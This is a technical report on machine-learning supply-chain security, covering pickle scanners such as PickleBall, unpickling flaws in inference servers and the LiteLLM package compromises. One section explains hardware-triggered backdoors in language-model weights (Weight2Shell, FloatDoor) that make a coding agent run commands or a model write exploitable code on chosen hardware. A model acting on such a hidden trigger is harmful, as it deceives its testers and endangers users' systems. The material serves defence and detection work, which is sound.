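Scanners can avoid the problem of incomplete lists by allowing only functions known to be safe. A pickle file can only call functions that already exist on the computer, including ones that run Python code supplied as text, so a list that permits only harmless functions leaves the file nothing dangerous to call. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how the company's scanner, Fickling, switched to a permitted list for this reason. After reviewing the published attacks, the company concluded that such a list would block every known technique.

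A permitted list rejects harmless functions that nobody has added to it yet, and the functions it needs depend on which library made the file. Pradhan and colleagues tested Fickling, which uses a permitted list, on 3,000 popular text-generation models that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe, and it flagged 2,834 of them (94%). PyTorch's restricted mode, which also uses a permitted list, rejected only 54 (1.8%). But it rejected 95 (38%) of the 252 harmless models collected by Kellas and colleagues, who deliberately chose libraries that define their own types of model.

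A permitted list also works only if each name still refers to the original function. Pradhan and colleagues built 1,000 malicious models that relied on a tampered package to replace a permitted Python class. The restricted mode rejected only 39 of them, and none of Hugging Face's five scanners flagged the sample the team uploaded. The problem lies more with the user's computer than with the scanners, because the victim has to install the attacker's package first, and a malicious package can do harm without any model.

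Hugging Face's version of Picklescan flagged samples of two other attacks in the study, while the open-source version missed all 3,000 malicious files. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the difference to Hugging Face's use of a permitted list as well as a forbidden one.

### How PickleBall works out what to permit

PickleBall saves people from writing a permitted list by hand for each library. It starts from the library's source code and the class of model that the user expects to load. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library in which a `Model` object contains a `Tensor` object. To rebuild the tensor, Python has to call a function named `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall would analyse the library as follows:

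1. It examines `Model`, which has no special instructions for rebuilding it. PickleBall allows files to import this class and adds the type of its contents, `Tensor`, to a queue.
2. It examines `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall allows files to import and call that function.
3. The function's only argument is a file name, which is plain text and needs no import. The queue is now empty, so the list is complete.

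A replacement for Python's pickle module enforces the list during loading. A file that tries to call a system command causes an error, because nothing in `Model` or `Tensor` needs that function.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. For the object-detection software YOLOv11, it permitted 1,816 imports but only 61 calls, so an attacker can use far fewer functions than the number of permitted imports suggests.

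Python doesn't require programmers to declare the types of their variables, so the analysis sometimes misses a class that a model needs. If a file imports something that isn't on the list of permitted imports, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and continues. It raises an error only if the program later uses the placeholder. Twelve models from the text-analysis library Flair included details of their training that PickleBall had not permitted, but they still loaded because nothing used those details.

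Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools:

| Tool | Malicious models stopped, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

ModelTracer missed almost half the malicious models because it checks for only a few actions, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, but not for reading or overwriting files. It caught 89% in the tests by Pradhan and colleagues, probably because more of those attacks used actions it checks for.

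The restricted mode could not load any models from four libraries, which accounted for all 95 of the harmless models it rejected. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but failed on two models that the restricted mode accepted from another library. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues attribute these 44 failures to inconsistent class names, since the files sometimes left out the first part of a class's full name. If the developers could fix this safely for all 44, PickleBall would load 97% of the harmless models.

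PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and made loading about 2% slower. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries for the tool to analyse them, though they expect better analysis software to make this unnecessary. PickleBall also needs the library and class of each model as input. Pradhan and colleagues left it out of their tests because a site with millions of models can't easily supply this information for each one. It would suit the maintainers of a library better, since they could publish a new list with every release.

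### Backdoors without code

None of these tools would find a backdoor in a model's weights. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only under certain conditions. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude this threat from PickleBall's aims. A model with a backdoor can use the safetensors format, which contains no executable code, and pass every scan for harmful code.

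*Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, demonstrates a backdoor that depends on the computer's hardware. CertiK's researchers modified a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When they typed a greeting with the model running on a Mac, Codex opened the Calculator app. Codex only replied politely when the model ran on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The weight files had identical hashes, and the program contained no check for the type of device.

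The two machines handled very small numbers differently. The model stores its weights in a 16-bit format that can represent 2⁻¹³⁰, and doubling that number should give 2⁻¹²⁹. CertiK doubled 4,096 positive and negative copies of 2⁻¹³⁰ on both machines. The A100 gave the correct answer every time, and the Mac always gave zero.

A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two values, one of which acts as a gate. If the gate's value is zero, the neuron contributes nothing to the answer. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that a tiny gate value could stay above zero on the Nvidia A100 but become zero on the Mac. CertiK first trained the model to request a tool, then trained such a gate to suppress the request. The gate suppressed the request on the A100 but not on the Mac, where its value was zero.

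*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a related attack on another Qwen model. One small set of added weights increases the numerical differences between machines, and another links a chosen machine's numerical results to harmful behaviour. The attack worked on several types of hardware, including Nvidia GPUs and Google's AI chips. In one test, the model wrote code with exploitable vulnerabilities on the chosen machine and behaved normally elsewhere. A company that tests a model on one type of hardware and runs it on another could easily miss the attack.

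CertiK recommends testing a model on the hardware where it will run. This would help catch a backdoor triggered by the hardware, but a model with a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could still pass the test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) looks for signs of a backdoor without assuming that the tester knows its trigger. It identifies three such signs but describes detection as inherently difficult because backdoored models behave normally almost all the time.

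An operator can still limit what a backdoor does. In CertiK's demonstration, Codex had permission to run commands on the user's computer. If it had needed her approval for each command, she would have seen a request to open Calculator in response to a greeting, and could have refused.

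## A flaw copied between inference servers

Pickled objects can also arrive over a network, in which case there is no model file for a scanner to check. Inference servers, which load a trained model and answer users' requests, often send such objects between their own processes. In November 2025 the company Oligo Security reported that six projects unpickled messages without checking who had sent them, and that some had copied the code from one another. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

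### Why the processes exchange Python objects

A large language model often needs several GPUs, so an inference server may run a separate worker process for each GPU. A scheduler groups users' requests into batches and sends them to the workers. A batch can contain text, settings and tensors nested in Python objects. To send it as JSON, a developer has to define every field and write code to convert the tensors. Pickle converts the whole object in one call, which is why Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* calls it "the path of least resistance" for projects where performance matters most.

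Many of these servers send messages using pyzmq, a Python package for the ZeroMQ messaging library. Its `send_pyobj` function pickles an object and sends it, and `recv_pyobj` receives and unpickles it, so a developer's code can use pickle without mentioning it by name.

LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so that servers can reuse them, uses pickle when a faster method isn't available. A worker and the cache server can share memory if they run on the same machine. If the cache is too large for the shared area, the worker gathers the data into chunks, pickles them and sends the bytes over ZeroMQ (LMCache, 2026).

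### From Llama Stack to five other projects

Llama Stack is Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. Its default inference code called `recv_pyobj` on an unauthenticated socket (a program's endpoint for network messages), so anyone who could reach the socket could run commands on the server. According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix on 10 October. Meta gave the flaw a severity score of 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3.

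The maintainer of pyzmq told Oligo that the function is only for trusted sources and that Llama Stack had made an unsafe choice by using it on an open socket. The pyzmq project then added a clear warning to its documentation.

Oligo found nearly identical code in five other projects. The table gives their responses up to November 2025, from Oligo's timeline, The Hacker News and the vulnerability records:

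| Project | CVE | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in version 0.0.41: JSON replaced pickle | October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Not fixed: a newer engine without the flaw was already the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | CVE-2025-23254 | Partial fix in version 0.18.2: the server authenticates messages before unpickling them | May 2025 |
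| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed: MessagePack, a compact data format, replaced pickle | June 2025 |
| SGLang | None listed | Partial fixes | By November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | No fix | – |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traced Modular's code to both vLLM and SGLang. The Llama Stack flaw was only the first one Oligo found, although The Hacker News calls it the root cause. Oligo doesn't identify a file that vLLM or Nvidia copied from Meta. Their developers may have arrived at the same design independently, since pyzmq makes it easy.

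### Fixes that left pickle in place

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* records that the maintainers decided not to fix it. The old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and fixing the flaw would have required extensive changes. The flaw affected only deployments that split a model across several machines, which the maintainers considered uncommon. They advised anyone still running the old engine across several machines to use a secure network.

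Nvidia added an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to check the code before it unpickles anything. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who takes over one worker can obtain the key and send harmful objects to the others.

In May 2026 Nvidia disclosed two more unpickling flaws in TensorRT-LLM. One involved the handles through which processes share a model's weights, according to Corgea's *CVE-2025-33255, CVE-2026-24142 NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM deserialization*. Nvidia's developers replaced the unrestricted loader with one that accepted only approved names. At first they approved every name that began with `torch`, and later narrowed this to the classes and number types that the handles need. Version 1.2 fixes both flaws.

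SGLang's developers kept adding code with the old flaw. On 5 November 2025, the month of Oligo's report, they added a message broker for models that generate images and other media. The broker unpickled any data it received. In February 2026, Orca found this flaw and a similar one in another component, and counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads`, Python's unpickling function, across the project. SGLang's maintainers did not reply to Orca or to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. By 7 April, CERT/CC had listed version 0.5.10 as the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), a record published in July by Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another unauthenticated SGLang socket that unpickled its messages.

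### Why a private network is not enough

Developers skip authentication on these sockets because they expect only the server's own machines to connect. That expectation can fail even when the operator follows the instructions. One vLLM feature for moving cached data between machines let operators specify a private address, but vLLM opened the connection through PyTorch's TCPStore. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) explains that TCPStore used this address only for outgoing connections and listened on every network the machine was connected to. PyTorch's maintainers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround in version 0.8.5.

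Other projects gave operators no working way to restrict access. vLLM's integration with Mooncake, another system for moving cached data, also listened on every network. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* notes that operators couldn't limit it to a private one. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives a related flaw in the same integration the maximum severity score of 10. SGLang's broker had an address setting, but the code didn't use it.

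Even on a private network, one compromised machine can attack the rest. In vLLM's old engine, the primary machine sent pickled messages to the secondary machines, so an attacker who controlled the primary could take over all of them. NVD adds that an attacker elsewhere on the network could impersonate the primary by redirecting its traffic. Corgea advises operators to ask whether anyone they don't trust, such as another customer of a shared cluster, can get data to the unpickling code, even if the server isn't on the internet.

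Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of them clearly part of working inference services. It searched for the greeting that every ZeroMQ socket sends, so the total also includes programs that never unpickle anything. There is less evidence of attacks. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the Llama Stack flaw when the CVE came out, according to GCVE (2024), and Orca knew of no attacks using the SGLang flaws it reported.

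### Tracing a message to the unpickling call

Taint tracking is a form of static analysis that follows untrusted data through a program. Places where this data enters are called sources, and dangerous operations are called sinks. Data from a source is tainted, and so is any value computed from it, unless the program first makes it safe. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path from the source to the sink.

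SGLang's broker provides a short example, based on the code that Orca published:

| Code | What the analyser records |
|---|---|
| `socket.bind(broker_endpoint)` | The socket accepts connections, and the address in `broker_endpoint` covers every network |
| `payload = await socket.recv()` | Source: `payload` holds bytes from the network, so it is tainted |
| `request_batch = pickle.loads(payload)` | Sink: the tainted value reaches the unpickling call, so the analyser reports it |

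A suitable rule would report any path on which bytes from a network socket reach `pickle.loads`, unless the program first verifies that a trusted sender produced them. Nvidia's HMAC check would satisfy this rule, but a check on the unpickled object would not, because it comes too late. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, LMDeploy, another inference server, checked that a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* lists version 0.16.0, released in August 2026, as the fix.

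The rule needs an addition to catch the Llama Stack flaw, because Meta's code called only `recv_pyobj`. The source and the sink are both inside pyzmq, where `recv_pyobj` receives the bytes and passes them to a helper function, along with `pickle.loads`, which the helper applies to them. An added rule could treat every call to `recv_pyobj` on a network socket as both source and sink. This is simpler than having an analyser follow the data into the library and work out that the helper calls `pickle.loads`.

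Taint tracking can also expose an incomplete fix. CERT/CC proposed a patch for SGLang that tried to decode each message as MessagePack and used pickle if that failed, so an attacker could still reach pickle by sending a message that wasn't valid MessagePack. A human reviewer might concentrate on the normal path, which is safe, but an analyser that also follows the error path would still report the flaw. The patch also made the broker listen only on its own machine by default, and Orca considered the two changes together acceptable as a temporary measure.

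An analyser recognises only the sources specified in its rules. CERT/CC found a third flaw in SGLang, in a script that unpickles saved crash reports. The rule above would miss it because the data comes from a file. Treating every file as a source would catch it, but would also produce warnings about files that only the operator can write.

### Why dependency scanners miss copied code

The public record for the vLLM flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), lists vLLM versions 0.5.2 to 0.8.5.post1 as affected. The copied file is part of SGLang's own source code, so a dependency scanner that looks for those vLLM versions would miss it. The scanner would find pyzmq among the dependencies, but pyzmq's `recv_pyobj` works as its developers intended.

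The scanner can warn users only after someone finds the copy and publishes a separate record for it. Oligo calls known flaws without a CVE "shadow vulnerabilities". The company sells a product that detects them while a program runs, so it has an interest in stressing this weakness of dependency scanners, but the weakness does follow from how the scanners work.

A scan that checks only an application's list of dependencies can miss even a flaw with its own CVE. Corgea points out that operators often get TensorRT-LLM as part of a ready-made container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The application's list may not mention TensorRT-LLM, so the operator has to scan the image too.

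Developers who copy a file could record which project and version it came from, then watch that project's security notices. SGLang's comment named vLLM, which would have been enough for a maintainer to connect the vLLM record with the copied file. Whoever fixes a flaw could also search other public projects for the same lines. Small edits can defeat a text search, but a taint rule still works after someone renames variables or moves the code, because it follows the data's path.

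### The same combination in LMCache

More projects with the same combination of pickle and open ZeroMQ sockets came to light in 2026. KTransformers, a program for running large models, had two such flaws, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), published in April, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), published in July.

On 7 October JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192 in LMCache, with a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) dates the first affected version, 0.3.9, to October 2025, a year after Meta had fixed Llama Stack. LMCache's messages used MessagePack, but one type could contain a pickled object, so a reviewer who looked no further than MessagePack would have missed the flaw. The cache server unpickled this object while still reading the message, before it checked the message's type.

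The flaw affected only installations that ran the cache as a separate server. By default that server listened only on its own machine, so a single-machine installation was safe from outsiders. But operators who wanted several machines to share a cache had to open the server to a network, and LMCache's example for Kubernetes opened it to every available network. The official container images also ran the server as root, the account with full control inside the container.

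No fix was available when JFrog disclosed the flaw, but LMCache has since released one. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as the first safe version. The developers replaced pickle with a MessagePack format that accepts only listed types. They also changed the example deployments to listen only on the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. Operators who based their own configuration on the old Kubernetes example should also check its listening address, because upgrading the package may not change it.

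OffSeq's list of changes does not include authentication, so someone who can reach an open cache server may still be able to send it valid requests, even though they can no longer send it a pickle. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user reported that outsiders could read other customers' cached data without logging in. LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed that report when The Hacker News covered it.

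## Poisoned packages and the LiteLLM compromises

An attacker can put harmful code into a package that people already install, rather than search for a flaw like the one in LMCache. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). An established package is a better target because users trust it and many automated systems fetch its newest version every time they run.

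### Two earlier attacks

In December 2022, the nightly version of PyTorch depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch's maintainers kept on their own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so an attacker did. The usual installation command made pip, Python's package installer, search both places. When both have a package with the same name, pip gives neither priority, and it chose the attacker's. From 25 to 30 December, Linux users who installed the nightly version this way received malware that copied login keys and other private files when a program imported the Triton library. Stable versions of PyTorch did not use the package. The maintainers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

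The attacker had not broken into any of PyTorch's systems, and a reviewer who read only PyTorch's code would have found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, someone had to notice that anyone could register one of the names in the dependency list.

In December 2024, an attacker compromised the real package of Ultralytics, the company behind recent versions of the YOLO object-detection software. Its build pipeline ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs called workflows. One workflow copied the branch name of a proposed change into a command without checking it, which let the attacker run code in the pipeline by putting it in the branch name. The attacker then tampered with stored files that later builds reused, and the pipeline published two versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, although the public source code was clean. Within days, someone published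 two more malicious versions using a PyPI token that the project no longer needed but had never revoked.

### March 2026: a security scanner leaks the publishing token

LiteLLM lets a program call language models from many companies through one interface. Organisations often run it as a shared gateway that stores their keys for all those companies. An infected gateway can therefore give an attacker an unusually valuable set of credentials, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out.

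LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the compromise of Trivy to a workflow that used the `pull_request_target` trigger. GitHub normally withholds a project's credentials from workflows started by a stranger's proposed change. This trigger makes the credentials available, so the stranger can steal them if the workflow also runs the stranger's code. Ultralytics had made the same mistake, and PyPI advises projects to avoid the trigger.

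A group known as TeamPCP used its access to Trivy to reach the projects that ran it. The times in the table come from Snyk, PyPI, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attackers redirect Trivy's GitHub Action to a version that steals credentials |
| 23 March, 12:58 | They compromise KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx |
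| 24 March, 10:39 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, using LiteLLM's own PyPI token |
| 24 March, 10:52 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| 24 March, 11:48 | Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch reports the malware on GitHub |
| 24 March, about 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report |
| 24 March, 12:44 | The attackers flood the GitHub report with comments, then close it |
| 24 March, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
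| 24 March, by 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |

A GitHub Action is a ready-made step that projects can add to their workflows. Many projects choose a version by its tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code. Whoever controls the repository can move a tag, so projects that specified a familiar version of Trivy's Action received the attackers' code. Specifying a commit hash instead would have protected them, because a hash always identifies the same code.

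It isn't clear exactly how the malicious Trivy code entered LiteLLM's pipeline. Snyk reports that the pipeline installed Trivy from a Linux package archive without specifying a version, but also that the GitHub Action stole the token. In either case, the scanner ran where it could read the token for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers then uploaded both malicious versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so anyone reading the code there would have seen nothing unusual.

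### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives an exposure time of 2 hours and 32 minutes. Forty minutes after the first upload was 11:19, about half an hour before McMahon's public report.

The download figures also favour PyPI's account. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. At that rate, there would be about 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000 installations, and 119,000 is 46% of that. This is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version automatically because the user had not specified one.

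The attackers tried to slow the response. They posted 88 comments under McMahon's report in 102 seconds, using 73 developer accounts they had taken over earlier. They then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to mark the report as "not planned". Users opened a new report and continued the discussion on other sites.

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims because one build pipeline can download the same package many times a day.

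Stolen credentials can also give attackers access to other packages. On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM releases, two malicious versions of the communications package telnyx appeared on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links them to the same campaign. Snyk reports that TeamPCP used an AI agent to help choose targets. Researchers at the security company Aikido described this as one of the first such cases in a supply-chain attack.

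### Why the startup file ran without an import

Version 1.82.7 contained malicious code hidden in `proxy_server.py`, part of LiteLLM's gateway. The code ran only when a program imported the gateway. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added `litellm_init.pth`, which ran without an import.

Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts. These files usually list extra folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, a feature some development tools depend on. When pip installed LiteLLM version 1.82.8, it placed the malicious `.pth` file in the folder that Python checks.

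Suppose a researcher installs a coding assistant that depends on LiteLLM, then stops using it. The next day she runs a short script that plots her training results. The script doesn't use LiteLLM, but if it runs in the same Python installation, Python reads the `.pth` file at startup and the malware runs before her first line of code. pip and many code editors also start Python, so they could trigger the malware too. In a build pipeline, the malware could run while the pipeline was still assembling the program.

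The same feature led to the attack's discovery. The malware started a second copy of Python, which read the `.pth` file and started a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. McMahon's machine froze while he was testing a code editor add-on that had installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, and he traced the problem to the new file. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) names only version 1.82.8 in its title and added 1.82.7 in an update at 12:30. If the attackers had stopped after 1.82.7, the quieter first release, users might have taken much longer to notice.

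The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. It also installed a program that checked for new instructions every five minutes. If the malware found a Kubernetes credential, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and install itself on every machine. One infected job could therefore endanger a whole training cluster if its credential allowed these actions, though few training jobs need permission for either.

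### Why the hashes matched

A Python package contains a list of its files with a hash for each, and PyPI publishes another hash for the whole package. If someone alters the package on its way to the user, the hashes no longer match and the installer can reject it. The attackers altered LiteLLM before they published it. They listed `litellm_init.pth` with its correct hash, and PyPI calculated the package hash from the malicious upload. The hashes therefore matched, which showed only that users had received what LiteLLM's account published.

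Hashes can still protect a user who recorded them before the attack. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. A lock file from 20 March would have named an older LiteLLM, so pip would never have downloaded version 1.82.8. But a lock file created at 11:00 on 24 March could have recorded the malicious version with its matching hash. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't create a proper lock file, because it records versions but not hashes.

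### What LiteLLM rebuilt

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week. It brought in two security companies, Mandiant and Veria Labs, and rebuilt its pipeline from scratch, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

- Security scans and tests ran in isolated environments.
- A separate repository handled releases, so that an intruder in the testing system would find it harder to reach the release credentials.
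- Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI token.
- Nobody could change the tag on a published Docker image, though this work was not yet complete for one of the two registries LiteLLM used.

With trusted publishing, a project tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish its package. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI gives it a short-lived token. The project doesn't have to store a publishing token, so a malicious scanner in another job has none to steal. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images, so users can check that an image came from LiteLLM.

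These changes addressed the March attack well. The isolated environments kept the scanner away from the release, and trusted publishing removed the credential it had stolen. But administrators of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation could still change the release repository and its rules, so an attacker who took over one of their accounts could compromise the new pipeline.

### October 2026: the pipeline publishes the malware

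The next attack began with a mistake in May, two months after the first compromise. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's account, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds a detailed timeline:

1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file that contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI coding agents. Staff soon noticed and overwrote the file. They decided to revoke the exposed keys but missed the master key.
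2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository.
3. That night, the attacker created temporary branches in two repositories and ran workflows that sent out the credentials available to them. These included GitHub tokens belonging to two maintainers. The attacker deleted the records of the runs within minutes.
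4. On the morning of 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from somewhere else. The repository's strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. The pipeline now fetched LiteLLM from "Berri-AI", a lookalike of the real account, "BerriAI".
5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:39 UTC, and Docker images followed at 11:46.
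6. Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23, and LiteLLM had removed the Docker images by 14:20.

Overwriting the file in May did not make the key safe, because automated tools constantly search GitHub for new credentials and an overwritten change can remain available to anyone who has its address. The key worked for another four and a half months. LiteLLM already knew about the leak, so better secret scanning would not have helped. It needed a check that every exposed key had stopped working.

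The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. Someone had given it the owner's personal token instead of creating a separate account with limited permissions. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes, but Jensen and Wang explain that this kind of token isn't subject to that check. Two-factor authentication on the owner's account therefore gave no protection once the attacker had the token.

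### What the rebuilt pipeline did and didn't stop

Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the hackers used two engineers' stolen GitHub tokens to push the malicious packages and approve them. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in its office. Earlier that week, staff had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release.

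However, the office device probably would not have stopped the attack. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. They believe the attacker used separate tokens to make the release look normal in the logs. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but the controls were not really independent if one token could switch off most of them.

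Part of the rebuild worked, because the attacker had to override the release repository's approval rules openly, which leaves a conspicuous entry in the logs. The override took place between 10:08 and 11:08, at least half an hour before the release. An alert to someone outside the GitHub organisation, or a forced delay after any change to the release rules, might have given LiteLLM time to react. It was the middle of the night in the United States, where LiteLLM is based, and its staff learned of the malicious release only shortly before 13:00 UTC.

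Trusted publishing also worked as designed, but it couldn't detect the attack because PyPI checks that the request comes from the right workflow, and this one did. LiteLLM writes that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

The new release relied on Python's startup files again. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found a credential stealer in a `.pth` file and a backdoor in `sitecustomize.py`, another file that Python runs each time it starts.

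*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

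LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every credential it used. In November it stopped signing its images with a stored key and switched to short-lived signing credentials. This protects against theft of the key, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the signing pipeline.

Supply-chain attacks have also hit other AI companies. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack. In November 2026, another attack hit Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents.

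### Which defences would have stopped which attacks

The table shows how eight defences perform against the four attacks described in detail, assuming that users made their lock files before each attack. During a waiting period, the installer ignores any version less than three days old. A signed attestation is a statement that identifies the workflow that built a package. A software bill of materials lists every component in a product. A standing credential stays valid until somebody revokes it.

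| Defence | torchtriton, 2022 | Ultralytics, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Not reliably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day waiting period | For the first three days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted publishing | No | Last two versions, with the old token revoked | Yes, with the scanner in a separate job | No |
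| Signed attestations | PyPI did not yet offer them | Last two versions, if users checked | Yes, if LiteLLM had issued them and users had checked | No |
| Software bill of materials | No | No | No | No |
| Malware scanning | No | Shortened the attack | Shortened the attack | Shortened the attack |
| Build jobs without standing credentials | No | Last two versions | Yes | Only in part |

Pinning means asking for an exact version of a package instead of the newest one. It protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. Snyk lists the coding assistant Aider as safe for the same reason. In the torchtriton case, pinning the version number alone would have given weak protection, because the attacker could have given the false package the same number as the real one. A hash recorded in a lock file would have exposed the difference,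 but few people who install nightly versions would have had a lock file, because they want the newest code.

Pins and hashes don't protect users when they update, which everyone has to do eventually. Waiting a few days before installing new releases can help. PyPI quarantined both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours, so a three-day wait would have been more than long enough. It would have worked less well against torchtriton, which stayed on PyPI for about five days. PyPI recommends setting the wait once for all installations on a computer. The installer uv already supported this setting in March, and pip was about to add it.

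Waiting also delays security fixes, and three days may be too long for a serious vulnerability now that attacks can follow a fix within hours. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default, and a user can override the wait for a single package. For its most severe vulnerabilities, LiteLLM has first given customers the fix through a private registry, then published it for everyone.

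A waiting period should still work if everyone adopts it, as long as some outside researchers examine new releases straight away. Users would no longer discover malware by installing a new release, as McMahon did in March, but Machluf works for a security company, and PyPI relies on outside researchers who regularly scan its packages. Waiting would fail against malware that stays harmless for the first week and that no scanner recognises.

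Detection was faster in the second LiteLLM attack than in the first, but PyPI's response was not. In March, the first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the first upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 72 minutes later. In October, Machluf reported the release after about 27 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 77 minutes after that. PyPI can quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted researchers report it, as it did with telnyx, but that quarantine still came almost two hours after the first report. Machines that install a new version within minutes of its release need protection that doesn't depend on someone else's report.

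A scanner on the user's computer could look for suspicious `.pth` files before pip installs a package. Snyk knew of no widely used pip add-on that did this. Such a check might have caught LiteLLM version 1.82.8, but not 1.82.7, whose malicious code was inside an ordinary Python file.

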